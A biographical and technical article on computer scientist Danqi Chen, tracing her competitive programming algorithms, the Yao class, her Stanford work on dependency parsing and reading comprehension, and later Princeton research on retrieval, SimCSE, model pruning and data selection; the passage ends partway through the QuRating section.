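# Danqi Chen: Career and Research from Tsinghua to Princeton

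## Who is Danqi Chen, and how did she come to computer science?

Danqi Chen (陈丹琦) is a computer scientist who works on natural language processing and large language models. She is an associate professor at Princeton University, where she co-leads the Princeton NLP Group and is an associate director of Princeton Language and Intelligence, the university's research initiative on large AI models. She entered Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2008 and graduated in 2012. She received her doctorate from Stanford in 2018 and joined Princeton in autumn 2019. On her home page, Chen also lists time as a research scientist at Facebook AI Research and Google DeepMind, and a year (2025–26) on the technical staff of Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company.

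Natural language processing, or NLP, is the study of how computers can analyse, use and produce human language. "Natural" distinguishes languages such as Chinese and English from programming languages. Translation programs and chatbots come from this field.

Most current work in NLP uses neural networks. A neural network is a program that turns input numbers into output numbers through layers of simple arithmetic, and its output depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers inside it. During training, the computer sets these numbers by running the network on an example, measuring how far the output is from the desired one, and shifting each adjustable number slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this with other examples many millions of times.

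A neural network works on numbers, so text must first be converted into numbers. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, sentence or passage. Similar meanings get similar lists, so the list for "river" is closer to the list for "stream" than to the list for "invoice". A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Given the words "The capital of France is", it assigns a probability to each possible next word, and a good model gives "Paris" most of the probability. A model that predicts well enough can also answer questions, write or follow instructions. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns from a large amount of general text. Later, smaller stages adapt it to particular uses.

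### Changsha and the 2008 olympiad

Chen grew up in Changsha, in southern China, where she attended Yali High School, and first became known for competitive programming. Contestants write programs to solve set problems, and judges run the programs on test data under a time limit. A correct program that runs too slowly loses points, so most of the skill is in finding a fast method and coding it without mistakes before the contest ends.

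Chen won a gold medal at the 2008 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the main world informatics contest for school pupils. Cairo hosted it from 16 to 23 August, with 283 contestants from 78 countries. According to the IOI's statistics, 24 of them won gold, which required at least 356 of 600 points. Chen also received an award from the International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP). Her *Awards* page describes it as being for the only female gold medalist.

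Very few girls competed. About 2.6% of the more than 5,000 contestants between 1989 and 2014 were female, according to *Episode 14* (Gupta, 2021), the page for a podcast interview with Chen. In the interview, Chen recalled that she had only one roommate in the Egyptian dormitory, "because there were very very few female participants". *An Update on the Female Presence at the IOI* (Maggiolo, 2015) gathered figures on contestants and team leaders and found the imbalance even greater than in computer science as a whole.

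Chen's lasting influence on competitive programming comes from two papers she wrote in Chinese at school, as a member of the national training squad for the 2008 olympiad. She never formally published either. According to her personal page, people now call the techniques "plug-like dynamic programming" and "CDQ's divide-and-conquer". CDQ are her initials (Chen Danqi), which her friends use as a nickname.

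### CDQ divide and conquer

Divide and conquer is a programming method that splits a problem into smaller problems of the same kind, solves those, and combines the answers. In the ordinary version, the parts are independent of each other. The version that bears Chen's initials handles cases where they are not. Items in the left half influence items in the right half, so the method needs an extra step to work out that influence, according to robert1003's programming tutorial *CDQ Divide and Conquer* (2020).

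A standard exercise shows how this works. Take a set of points, each with three coordinates, and count the pairs in which one point is smaller than the other in all three. The obvious program compares every point with every other. The divide-and-conquer program goes as follows:

1. Sort the points by their first coordinate.
2. Split the sorted list in half.
3. Count the pairs inside each half by applying the same procedure to it, down to single points, which contain no pairs.
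4. Count the pairs that have one point in each half.
5. Add the three counts.

The saving comes from step 4. Every point in the left half has a smaller first coordinate than every point in the right half, so the program can ignore that coordinate and solve a two-dimensional problem instead of a three-dimensional one. It sorts each half by the second coordinate and goes through the right-hand points in that order. Before handling each one, it adds the third coordinate of every left-hand point with a smaller second coordinate to a tally. It then looks up how many entries in the tally are below the right-hand point's third coordinate, which gives the number of left-hand points smaller in all three coordinates.

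For example, the points (1,2,1), (2,1,3), (3,3,2) and (4,4,4) are already sorted by their first coordinate. The left half holds (1,2,1) and (2,1,3), which do not form a pair because the second coordinate falls from 2 to 1. In the right half, (3,3,2) is smaller than (4,4,4) in every coordinate, which gives one pair.

The program then counts the pairs across the split, starting with (3,3,2). Both left-hand points have a second coordinate below 3, so the program adds their third coordinates, 3 and 1, to the tally. Only the 1 is below 2, so (3,3,2) forms one pair, with (1,2,1). The tally still holds 3 and 1 when the program reaches (4,4,4), and both are below 4, so (4,4,4) forms two more pairs. That makes three pairs across the split and four in all.

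With four points, the divide-and-conquer program offers no advantage, because a person can check all six pairs by eye. With N points, there are N(N−1)/2 pairs, a number that grows with the square of N. The program halves the list about log N times, and the sorting and tallying at each level take about N log N steps, so the total grows as N(log N)². Lecture notes from the University of California, Santa Barbara derive the same bound from the recurrence T(N) = 2T(N/2) + O(N log N) and extend the method to any number of dimensions. For 100,000 points, checking every pair takes about five billion comparisons, while N(log N)² is about 28 million. Each of those 28 million steps takes somewhat longer than a single comparison, but the program is still much faster than checking every pair.

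Chen's paper begins with a harder problem, "Cash", from China's 2007 national olympiad, and does not include this exercise. She named the paper after the problem, calling it *从《Cash》谈一类分治算法的应用* (roughly, "Uses of a class of divide-and-conquer algorithms, starting from 'Cash'") (Chen, 2008). In "Cash", a trader knows in advance the prices of two kinds of voucher, A and B, on each of n days, and the ratio in which the exchange sells them each day. The task is to find the most money the trader can have at the end.

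If changing all the money into vouchers on day j would yield f(j) of type A and g(j) of type B, those vouchers are worth f(j)·A(i) + g(j)·B(i) on a later day i, where A(i) and B(i) are that day's prices. The program must find the best j for every i. Trying all earlier days takes on the order of n² steps, too slow for the contest's data. Contestants knew a faster method that treats each day j as a point with coordinates f(j) and g(j). The best choice always lies on the outer edge of the set of points, and a balanced tree (a data structure that keeps items sorted as new ones arrive) can maintain that edge, cutting the work to about n log n steps. But such a tree is hard to write correctly during a contest, and Chen remarked, with a frowning face, that her own version ran to more than 6k of code.

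Her alternative solves the left half of the days completely, uses the results to update the best choices for the right half, and then solves the right half. Unlike in counting pairs, the order matters here because a day in the right half cannot be a candidate for later days until the program has computed its value, which depends on the left half. Once the left half is finished, its points no longer change, so the program can use a simple stack to find their outer edge once. It then matches that edge in a single sweep against the right-hand days, already sorted by price ratio.

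The running time is again about n log n, and the slowest official test took 0.2 seconds. Chen's method is no faster than the tree and uses more memory, which grows as n log n instead of n. She recommended it because it is much easier to program.

Her other example, "Mokia", from the 2007 Balkan olympiad, is closer to the counting exercise. A program receives up to 160,000 instructions to add a number to a cell of a huge square board, mixed with up to 10,000 requests for the total inside a rectangle. An addition counts towards a request only if it came earlier and falls inside the rectangle, so time serves as the first coordinate. Chen split the list of instructions by time, which let her replace a two-dimensional data structure with a one-dimensional one.

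In both problems, as she put it, the method turns an online problem into an offline one. The program takes the whole list of events and works through it in whatever order is convenient, instead of responding to each event as it arrives. The technique does not apply when each answer has to be given before the next request comes in.

### Plug dynamic programming

The longer of the two papers, *基于连通性状态压缩的动态规划问题* ("Dynamic programming problems based on compressed connectivity states"; Chen, 2008), deals with puzzles on a grid. Dynamic programming means solving a problem in stages and storing, at each stage, only what later stages need. Chen opened with the travelling salesman problem, in which a salesman must visit every city once and return home by the shortest route. Planning the rest of his trip requires knowing which cities he has visited and where he is now, but not the order of the earlier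 visits. For 15 cities, ignoring that order reduces the work from checking more than a trillion orderings to several million steps.

Her main example is counting the closed loops that pass through every free cell of a board exactly once. The board may have up to 12 rows and 12 columns, and some cells are blocked. The program goes through the board cell by cell. A "plug" is a side of a cell that the loop crosses, so each free cell has exactly two plugs out of a possible four. A "contour line" separates the cells already decided from those not yet decided, and only the plugs on that line can affect the rest of the board.

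The program must also record which of those plugs belong to the same piece of path, or it would count boards with several separate small loops. Chen's notation does this with three symbols: opening bracket, closing bracket, and no plug. Brackets work because the pieces of path above the contour line never cross and each has two ends on the line, so the ends pair off exactly as brackets do in a correct formula. When a new cell joins two pieces, the program changes at most one other bracket. It lets a cell close a loop only if that cell is the last free one.

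On an open 12-by-12 board, this cut the running time to 140 milliseconds, from 499 with the best version of the older numbering. The rest of the paper applies the idea to unclosed paths, board colouring, spanning trees and a fireworks game. In one test of the game, discarding hopeless positions reduced the number of states from 18 million to about 11,000.

### The Yao class

The autumn after the olympiad, Chen entered Tsinghua's special pilot class in computer science, known as the Yao class. Andrew Yao, winner of the 2000 Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, founded it in 2005 to train researchers who could lead their field internationally. Tsinghua University's guide for applicants, *清华大学 2023 年“姚班”报考指南* (2023), describes the class. It recruits partly through the science olympiads. Students spend two years on intensive basic training in computer science and two on specialized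 subjects such as theory, security, systems and artificial intelligence. All core courses are in English. Each student has a research tutor from the first year, and third-year students can spend a paid semester at a university abroad.

The guide is recruitment material written eleven years after Chen graduated and after the class was reformed in 2022, so some details may not match her experience. According to the guide, more than thirty of the class's 587 graduates held faculty posts by the time it was written. Tengyu Ma, who entered in the same year as Chen, became a professor at Stanford.

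Chen spent part of her degree as an exchange student at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, with a Mong Man Wai Scholarship in 2010. She also kept competing, now in the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC). Teams of three students share one computer for five hours, according to National Taiwan University's *NTU Won Third Place in 2010 ACM ICPC Contest* (2010). Between 2008 and 2010, she won three championships and seven gold medals in the Asian regional contests.

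The 2010 World Finals took place in Harbin on 5 February. PR Newswire's *Students of Shanghai Jiaotong University Crowned World Champions* reported that 103 teams reached the finals, from a field of more than 7,109. Tsinghua finished sixth and won a silver medal, as gold went to the top four teams.

As an undergraduate at Tsinghua, Chen won a top scholarship for first-year students, three scholarships for overall merit, and the silver medal of the Yao Award in 2011. When she graduated in 2012, the university named her an outstanding graduate and gave her a prize for her dissertation.

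### From algorithms to language

Up to this point, Chen appeared to be heading toward algorithms. "I really like the beauty of algorithms," she told Gupta in 2021, long after she had changed fields. *Ushering Machines into the World of Human Knowledge*, a Princeton profile (Hulette, 2019), gives her account of the change. As a girl she was drawn to the humanities but also excelled at mathematics. She later took up programming and spent long hours coding algorithms and looking for efficient solutions to logical and mathematical problems. She began NLP research only in graduate school and immediately felt that it was "the best of both worlds," because it draws on mathematics, statistics and linguistic theory while staying close to the humanities and social sciences.

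This recollection dates from some years later, and it explains why the subject attracted her better than how she first encountered it. Chen kept one preference after the move. She told Hulette that she was most excited by "simple yet fundamental approaches that actually work in practice". At school she had made much the same case for her solution to "Cash", which ran no faster than the balanced tree but could be written within the contest's time limit.

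## What did her doctoral research at Stanford achieve?

Chen moved to Stanford in 2012 and spent six years on her doctorate under Christopher Manning, one of the founders of the university's NLP group. In the acknowledgments of her thesis, *Neural Reading Comprehension and Beyond* (2018), she recalled that when she arrived she could barely speak fluent English and had never heard the term "natural language processing". Stanford required her to take five English courses. Neural networks were just beginning to displace older methods in AI at the time, and her doctoral work applied them first to analyzing grammar and then to answering questions about a text.

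### The 2014 dependency parser

A dependency parse shows a sentence's grammar by linking each word to the word it depends on and labeling the link. In "She reads long novels", the main word is "reads". "She" depends on it as its subject and "novels" as its object, while "long" depends on "novels". At the time, many language programs needed this parse before they could do anything else with a sentence.

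The parser that Chen and Manning (2014), in *A Fast and Accurate Dependency Parser using Neural Networks*, described builds the map through a series of small moves. The words of the sentence wait in a line, called the buffer. The parser works on them in a pile, called the stack, which at first holds only an artificial word, ROOT. It has three kinds of move:

- "Shift" takes the next word from the buffer and puts it on top of the stack.
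- "Left-arc" makes the second word on the stack a dependent of the top word, and removes that second word.
- "Right-arc" makes the top word a dependent of the word beneath it, and removes the top word.

For the example sentence, the moves go as follows.

| Move | Stack afterwards (top at right) | Buffer afterwards | Link added |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | ROOT | She reads long novels . | |
| Shift | ROOT She | reads long novels . | |
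| Shift | ROOT She reads | long novels . | |
| Left-arc | ROOT reads | long novels . | "She" is the subject of "reads" |
| Shift, shift | ROOT reads long novels | . | |
| Left-arc | ROOT reads novels | . | "long" modifies "novels" |
| Right-arc | ROOT reads | . | "novels" is the object of "reads" |
| Shift | ROOT reads . | (empty) | |
| Right-arc | ROOT reads | (empty) | the full stop belongs to "reads" |
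| Right-arc | ROOT | (empty) | "reads" is the main word |

Every word enters the stack once and leaves it once, so the number of moves is only twice the number of words (counting the full stop as a word). The hard part is choosing the right move each time. Chen and Manning's parser is "greedy", meaning it takes the move with the highest score and never goes back, so one wrong choice can lead to more.

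Earlier parsers chose their moves using hand-designed features. A feature might be "the top word is 'novels' and the one below it is 'reads'", and the parser learned a weight for each. Most of the millions of features appeared too rarely in the training data for the parser to learn a reliable weight. The designers also missed some useful combinations, however many they listed. Looking up the features was slow too, taking more than 95% of the running time in Chen and Manning's experiments.

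Chen and Manning replaced the features with embeddings. At each step, the parser takes 18 words from set places in and around the stack and buffer, along with their 18 parts of speech and 12 labels from links it has already made. Each of these 48 items has an embedding of 50 numbers, so 2,400 numbers go into a small neural network, which scores every possible move. What the network learns about a common word carries over to rarer words with similar embeddings. Chen and Manning were also the first, as far as they knew, to give embeddings to parts of speech and link labels. After training, the embeddings for plain, comparative and superlative adjectives lay close together, although they had not built that relationship into the network.

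Each of the 200 units in the network's middle layer adds up its weighted inputs and cubes the total. Multiplying out a cube such as (a + b + c)³ gives terms like abc, which depend on three inputs at once, so a unit can respond to a combination of three items. Designers of the older features had tried to list such combinations by hand. Cubing raised accuracy by about one percentage point over the usual functions.

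On the test portion of the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of parsed English sentences, the parser attached 92.0% of words to the right word and processed 1,013 sentences a second. (The 92.2% in the paper's abstract is the score on the development data, which was used to choose the final version.) MSTParser, a popular program that compares whole parses, was equally accurate but parsed only 12 sentences a second. The fairest comparison is with a parser that Chen and Manning wrote themselves, which used the same moves but traditional features. It scored 89.7% at 51 sentences a second, so the network made the parser more accurate and about twenty times faster.

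Stanford released the program for English and Chinese, according to the Stanford NLP Group's *Neural Network Dependency Parser* page. Chen and Manning had suggested combining their network with a search over several candidate parses to make up for the greedy choices. Google's SyntaxNet, an open-source parser from 2016, combined a similar network with such a search.

### What a reading test measured

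Chen next studied reading comprehension, the task of answering questions about a given passage. Researchers had valued it as a test since the 1970s because a question can probe any aspect of understanding. But people had to write the questions, and a typical collection held only a few hundred passages, too few to train a neural network.

In 2015, Karl Moritz Hermann and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind found a way to generate questions automatically. Articles on the CNN and Daily Mail websites came with bullet-point summaries. A program removed one name from a bullet point, and the task was to work out that name from the article. For example, one CNN article reported that the official Star Wars universe was getting its first gay character, and the matching question was "characters in ___ movies have gradually become more diverse".

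A system could answer such a question from general knowledge without reading the article. To prevent this, the program replaced every name with a numbered marker, so that "Star Wars" became "@entity6" throughout. The method produced about 380,000 training questions from CNN and 880,000 from the Daily Mail.

In *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016) investigated how much reading these questions required. They first built two fairly simple systems to see how well such systems would do. One was a conventional classifier with eight kinds of hand-designed feature, such as how often a name occurs in the article. It answered 67.9% of the CNN test questions correctly, more than any of DeepMind's neural networks.

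The other was a simplified version of a DeepMind network, and it used a mechanism called attention. The network first computes an embedding q for the question and an embedding pᵢ for each word of the article in its context. It then gives each word a weight according to its relevance to the question:

αᵢ = exp(qᵀW pᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(qᵀW pⱼ)

Here W is a grid of numbers that the network learns. The weights add up to 1, and words that matter to the question get most of the total. The network then computes the weighted average o = Σᵢ αᵢpᵢ and uses it to pick one of the names in the article. The network answered 73.6% of the CNN questions and 76.6% of the Daily Mail questions correctly, seven to ten points above the earlier results. The gain came mostly from this formula for the weights, which is simpler than DeepMind's.

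In their second approach, Chen and her co-authors went through 100 randomly chosen CNN questions by hand and sorted them by what it took to answer them.

| What the question required | Questions | Classifier correct | Neural network correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching almost identical wording | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Recognizing a paraphrase in one sentence | 41 | 32 | 39 |
| Using a partial clue | 19 | 14 | 17 |
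| Combining several sentences | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Unanswerable because of an error in the markers | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Ambiguous or too hard for people | 17 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 66 | 74 |

The marker errors came from the program that decides which expressions refer to the same thing. In one article it gave the same fraternity two different numbers, which broke the link between the question and the sentence with the answer. Some of the hard questions were hard only because of the markers. One asked whose plane had crashed because of pilot error and snow, and the article listed several people on board, each identified only by a number.

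A quarter of the questions thus had no answer that a careful human could find with confidence. This limited accuracy to around 75%, plus some lucky guesses. The network had already reached that level, so a better system had almost nothing left to gain. It correctly answered 69 of the 73 questions that could be answered from a single sentence. With only 100 questions, the 25% figure could easily be off by eight points either way, and it rests on the researchers' own judgment of which questions were too hard. But five networks voting together reached only 77.6% on the full CNN test, and other groups' results were levelling off at similar scores.

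The test was meant to show whether a machine could understand a long article, but it hardly ever required combining information from two sentences, as the 2 in the fourth row shows. The neural network beat the classifier mainly at recognizing paraphrases. This was a real advance, but it gave little evidence of whether the network could reason.

### DrQA and the whole of Wikipedia

A better test, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), appeared in the same year. Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues paid people to write questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. Each answer is a stretch of words in the paragraph. But systems still received the right paragraph with each question, while someone looking up a fact has to find the paragraph first. Answering questions without a given passage is called open-domain question answering.

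Chen began work on DrQA, a question-answering system, as an intern at Facebook AI Research. *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (Chen, Fisch and colleagues, 2017) presented the system, which searched all of English Wikipedia, just over five million articles, to answer questions such as "How many of Warsaw's inhabitants spoke Polish in 1933?"

The first component, the Document Retriever, picks five articles without using machine learning. It counts the words that an article shares with the question and gives rare words more weight, so "Warsaw" counts for far more than "many". It does the same with pairs of neighboring words, such as "spoke Polish", which preserves a little of the word order.

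The second component, the Document Reader, is a neural network that goes through the five articles paragraph by paragraph. For each word, it starts from an embedding and adds simple information, including whether the word also occurs in the question and how close it is in meaning to the question's words (as "car" is to "vehicle"). A recurrent network then processes the words in sequence, in both directions, and adjusts each word's representation to its context.

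The reader uses these numbers to compute two scores for every word, one for being the first word of the answer and one for being the last. For each possible stretch of up to 16 words, it multiplies the first word's start score by the last word's end score. The stretch with the highest product across all the paragraphs becomes the answer, which is 833,500 for the Warsaw question.

The comparison with question words mattered a great deal. The reader scored 78.8 on SQuAD by F1, which measures how far the words of its answers overlap with those of the correct ones. Removing either the check for identical words or the comparison of meanings lowered the score by 1.5 points, while removing both lowered it by 19.4. Either one could largely replace the other, but the network needed some direct way to match the paragraph with the question.

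DrQA's reading component gave the exact correct answer to 69.5% of SQuAD's development questions when given the right paragraph, and to 49.4% when given only the right article. DrQA answered 27.1% correctly when it had to search all of Wikipedia, or 29.8% after training on additional sets of questions.

The five retrieved articles contained the text of the answer 77.8% of the time, so much of the loss in accuracy came after the search. Even without a search, accuracy was twenty points lower when the reader was given the right article instead of the right paragraph, because an article has many sentences on the same topic and the reader often chose the wrong one.

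Some of the questions were also unclear without the paragraphs they were written about. Someone looking at a paragraph about a school could ask "What individual is the school named after?" without saying which school. Chen cited an estimate that about a third of SQuAD's questions depend on their context in this way, and she left the dataset out of the open-domain results in her thesis. The drop from 69.5% to 27.1% therefore somewhat overstates the difficulty of open-domain answering.

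Results on questions from other sources give a fairer picture. On questions from TREC, a series of competitions in text search, DrQA got 25.4% right using only Wikipedia, while YodaQA, an older system that also drew on databases, got 31.3%. On a set of questions designed around one such database, DrQA was much further behind, with 20.7% to YodaQA's 39.8%. The argument for DrQA was that it came fairly close to YodaQA with a far simpler design, which used one source and no hand-written linguistic rules.

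The extra training data came from a method that other researchers had used for a different task. Many collections had questions and answers but no passages, so Chen and colleagues ran the retriever on each question and kept paragraphs that contained the known answer. Some of these paragraphs mentioned the answer without supporting it, but they took almost no effort to collect and improved the results on every set of questions.

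Other groups soon borrowed parts of DrQA. Most systems for FEVER, a well-known automated fact-checking task, used DrQA's retriever to find relevant Wikipedia articles but not its reader, according to *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020). In her thesis, Chen proposed a retriever that would learn from data, and she later helped develop one, dense passage retrieval.

### CoQA

All of these tests treat each question separately, but people tend to ask several in a row. For *CoQA*, Reddy, Chen and Manning (2018) collected 127,000 questions from about 8,400 conversations. In each conversation, one paid worker asked questions about a passage and another answered them. The passages came from seven kinds of text, including children's stories, news and school exams.

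In a conversation about a woman's 80th birthday, the questioner asks whether she expected visitors, then "How many?" and then "Who?" The last question makes sense only after the earlier ones. The answer to "How many?" is "Three", which a system like DrQA's reader could not copy because the word does not appear in the relevant part of the story. Answerers marked the text that supported each answer, and the software copied it into the answer box for them to edit into a natural reply. About two-thirds of the final answers were still stretches of the passage. When questioners typed a word from the passage, the software prompted them to rephrase, which made simple word matching less useful than on SQuAD.

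In a sample of 150 questions, about 70% depended on something earlier in the conversation. The best model at release used the DrQA reader to select a passage and a second network to turn that passage into a natural answer. Its F1 score was 65.1, compared with 88.8 for people.

### The thesis and its open questions

Chen submitted the thesis in December 2018. The first part covers reading comprehension, including the CNN/Daily Mail study and the neural reader, and the second covers DrQA and CoQA as applications. She argued that reading comprehension may be the most suitable test of language understanding because researchers can write questions about whatever they care about. She also argued that a good reading system would be a key component of search engines and digital assistants.

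Her own evidence casts some doubt on the first half of that argument. Two years earlier she had shown that a popular reading test required very little reading, and the thesis made a similar case against SQuAD. By October 2018, BERT, a pretrained language model from Google, had passed the estimated human score on SQuAD, with an F1 of 91.8 against 91.2. Yet a combination of seven BERT models still made mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make. For example, one passage said that the Carolina Panthers had advanced to their second Super Bowl. When asked how many times the team had been there, the system answered "eight", a number that referred to other teams in the same paragraph.

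She also cited an experiment by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who added one misleading, irrelevant sentence to the end of each passage. The average score of the reading systems they tested fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. Chen concluded that the systems relied heavily on surface similarities between question and passage. On this view, reading comprehension can still be a good test, but a high score on one dataset is weak evidence of understanding.

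She left three questions open. The first was how to measure progress when a system could do well on one dataset and badly on the next. She suggested using exams written for people and testing each system on many datasets together. The second was whether better pretraining or better network design mattered more. BERT had a simple design and owed its success to pretraining, but she thought it "too coarse" for complex reasoning. She expected future systems to need separate modules, and perhaps explicit grammatical structure like that produced by her parser. The third was how many training examples a reading system needs, since pretraining seemed to reduce the number.

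On the second question, pretraining has gone much further than she expected, and the leading language models don't use a separate parser. Models also passed the human score on CoQA in 2019, within about a year of its release. Today's language models can answer all these kinds of questions without special training, and the tests no longer distinguish the best models.

### Honors

Princeton University's *Danqi Chen* page lists two outstanding paper awards from her time at Stanford. The first was for the CNN/Daily Mail study, at the 2016 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). The second was at EMNLP 2017, another leading NLP conference, for *Position-aware Attention and Supervised Data Improve Slot Filling*, a paper by Yuhao Zhang, Victor Zhong, Chen, Gabor Angeli and Manning. Slot filling means finding facts in text, such as a person's employer, to complete database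 entries.

Chen held a Microsoft Research Women's Fellowship in 2013–14 and also received a fellowship from Facebook. In 2019, Stanford gave her thesis the Arthur Samuel Best Doctoral Thesis Award.

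## How did her research move from reading systems to training language models?

Chen's thesis had left open whether better pretraining or better network design mattered more. In 2019, before she started at Princeton, she joined a project at Facebook AI that gave strong evidence for pretraining.

### Training BERT for longer

Google trained the BERT network to predict tokens (words or pieces of words) that had been hidden in a text. It also trained the network to predict whether one passage followed another in the original text. Other groups soon published designs with higher scores, but they often also trained on more text and for longer, so it was hard to tell where the gains came from.

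*RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) kept BERT's network but changed its training. Yinhan Liu, Myle Ott, Naman Goyal and Jingfei Du led the work equally, and Chen was sixth of the ten authors. The team dropped BERT's second training exercise, which didn't help. They also hid different tokens each time a passage came up, used only full-length inputs, and trained on about 8,000 sequences at a time instead of 256. Most of these changes made little difference individually, but scores on SQuAD 2.0, a version of SQuAD that includes unanswerable questions, rose more when the team combined them and trained for longer.

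| Model | Text | Sequences per update | Updates | F1 on SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 16 GB | 256 | 1,000,000 | 81.8 |
| RoBERTa | 16 GB | 8,000 | 100,000 | 87.3 |
| RoBERTa, more text | 160 GB | 8,000 | 100,000 | 87.7 |
| RoBERTa, more text and longer training | 160 GB | 8,000 | 500,000 | 89.4 |

The model in the second row was trained on about the same text as BERT, but 100,000 steps of 8,000 sequences each make 800 million sequences, about three times BERT's 256 million, so part of that first jump also comes from more training. Liu and colleagues concluded that BERT was "significantly undertrained". Their best model slightly outscored XLNet, a newer design, and they thought even this model would improve with further training.

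RoBERTa suggested that researchers should train existing designs properly before adding the separate modules that Chen had expected. But proper training took a lot of computing power. The run in the second row used 1,024 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculation in AI training, for about a day.

### Contrastive learning

A keyword search like DrQA's has trouble with the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" if the relevant passage calls Sauron a "villain". In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020), a team led by Vladimir Karpukhin and Barlas Oğuz of Facebook AI built the kind of learned retriever that Chen had proposed in her thesis. Chen, now at Princeton, was the seventh of eight authors.

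Their system uses two BERT networks. One turns each of 21 million Wikipedia passages into an embedding of 768 numbers, which the system computes once and stores. The other turns each incoming question into an embedding of the same length. To score a passage, the system multiplies its embedding by the question's, number by number, and adds up the results. The highest-scoring passages go to a reader, as in DrQA.

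Contrastive learning trains the two networks to give matching items similar embeddings and other items different ones. For a question with one right passage, whose score is s⁺, and several wrong ones with scores sⱼ⁻, the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) is:

loss = −log [ exp(s⁺) / (exp(s⁺) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ⁻)) ]

The fraction is the probability that the system assigns to the right passage. Suppose the right passage scores 3 and two wrong ones score 1 and 0. The exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, so the right passage gets 20.1/23.8, or 0.84, and the loss is 0.17. If the right passage had scored 1 and the wrong ones 3 and 0, its probability would have been 0.11 and the loss 2.17, and training would have changed the networks much more.

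The wrong passages take little work to find. The program processes 128 questions together, each with its right passage, and for each question it uses the other 127 passages as wrong answers. It also adds a harder wrong passage for each question, one that shares many words with the question but lacks the answer.

Karpukhin and colleagues compared their retriever with BM25, a standard keyword method. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the retriever's top 20 passages included the answer for 78.4% of questions, against 59.1% for BM25. The gains on three other sets ranged from 9 to 18 points. A thousand training questions were enough to beat BM25 on Natural Questions, because pretraining had already taught BERT much of what the task required.

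SQuAD was the exception, with 63.2% against BM25's 68.8%. Its question writers could see the passages and reused many of their words, which favors keyword search. Other researchers later improved the training method. *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models*, a 2022 survey, reports that one of the resulting systems, RocketQA, was more accurate on question answering.

Dense passage retrieval needed pairs of questions and passages. In *SimCSE*, Gao, Yao and Chen (2021) found a way to train sentence embeddings without labeled pairs. Tianyu Gao, Chen's doctoral student, and Xingcheng Yao, a visiting undergraduate from Tsinghua, were equal lead authors. Chen was last author, a position that usually goes to the project's senior researcher.

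SimCSE uses dropout, a standard technique that randomly sets some values inside a network to zero during training, here about a tenth of them. When the same sentence goes through the network twice, dropout zeroes different values each time, so the two embeddings differ slightly. SimCSE treats these two embeddings as a matching pair and the other sentences in the batch as wrong answers. The loss is almost the same as before, except that the score is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, divided by a constant.

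The researchers tested the embeddings by comparing their similarity scores with people's ratings of the same sentence pairs. A score of 100 means the pairs fall in the same order by both measures. On one test, SimCSE scored 82.5. Deleting one word from one copy of each sentence lowered the score to 75.9, and using the same dropout pattern for both copies lowered it to 43.6.

The small differences matter because identical copies always match perfectly, so training on them can only push different sentences apart. When Gao and colleagues tracked the embeddings, they found that this also separated sentences that people had rated as very similar.

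SimCSE averaged 76.3 across seven tests, 4.2 points above the previous best. A second version used labeled data in which people had written two new sentences for each original, one that must be true if the original is and one that must be false. The true sentence served as the match and the false one as an especially hard wrong answer, which raised the average to 81.6.

### Smaller models from larger ones

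By 2023, the leading language models were far larger than BERT, and training even a small one from scratch took about a trillion tokens of text. Meta had released its Llama models for others to use, and in *Sheared LLaMA*, Xia, Gao and colleagues (2023) asked whether they could shrink one of these instead of training a new model. Mengzhou Xia, another of Chen's doctoral students, led the work, and Chen was last author.

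They started from LLaMA2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and made models with 2.7 billion and 1.3 billion. Their program attaches a mask to each removable part, such as a layer or an attention head (one of many attention mechanisms that work side by side). The mask is 1 to keep the part and 0 to remove it. The program learns the masks along with the network's parameters to find the parts whose removal does the least harm.

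The pruned model must also have a shape that the researchers chose in advance. If a layer should end up with H heads and its masks are z, the program adds a penalty of λ(Σz − H) + φ(Σz − H)², which is zero when exactly H heads remain. It adjusts λ and φ during training to enforce the target. Xia and colleagues copied their target shapes from existing models because the irregular networks produced by earlier pruning methods ran more slowly.

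Pruning damages the model, so most of the computation goes into training it further. The researchers used 0.4 billion tokens for pruning and 50 billion for further training. The pruned model recovered quickly on code but slowly on general web text, so their program periodically compares the error on each kind of text with a target. If the error is 0.2 too high, the program multiplies that text's share of the training data by e^0.2, or about 1.22, and then rescales all the shares to add up to 100%. The share of C4, a large collection of web pages, rose from 15% to 49%.

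The 2.7-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7% on a set of standard tasks. OpenLLaMA-3B-v2, a model of similar size trained on a trillion tokens, averaged 55.7%. The smaller pruned model scored 51.0%, against 50.0% for TinyLlama, which was trained on three trillion tokens. The original LLaMA2-7B scored much higher, at 64.6%.

Xia and colleagues estimated that they used 3% of the compute needed to train a comparable model from scratch. That figure excludes the compute Meta used to train LLaMA2-7B, the larger model they pruned. It is the relevant figure for anyone who can already download the large model, but pruning can't replace the initial, compute-intensive training run.

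### Choosing the training text

Another way to save computation is data selection, choosing which texts to train on. Developers already removed duplicates and obvious junk from web text, but judging the quality of the remaining pages was harder. *QuRating* (Wettig, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to do this. Alexander Wettig, also Chen's doctoral student, led the work, and Chen was again last author.

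The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 two texts at a time and asked which had the better writing style, contained more facts and trivia, had more educational value, or required more expertise. Comparisons proved more reliable than marks out of ten. In a small check with ten documents, the model's comparisons agreed with the researchers' own ranking at 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement, and its individual marks at 0.61.

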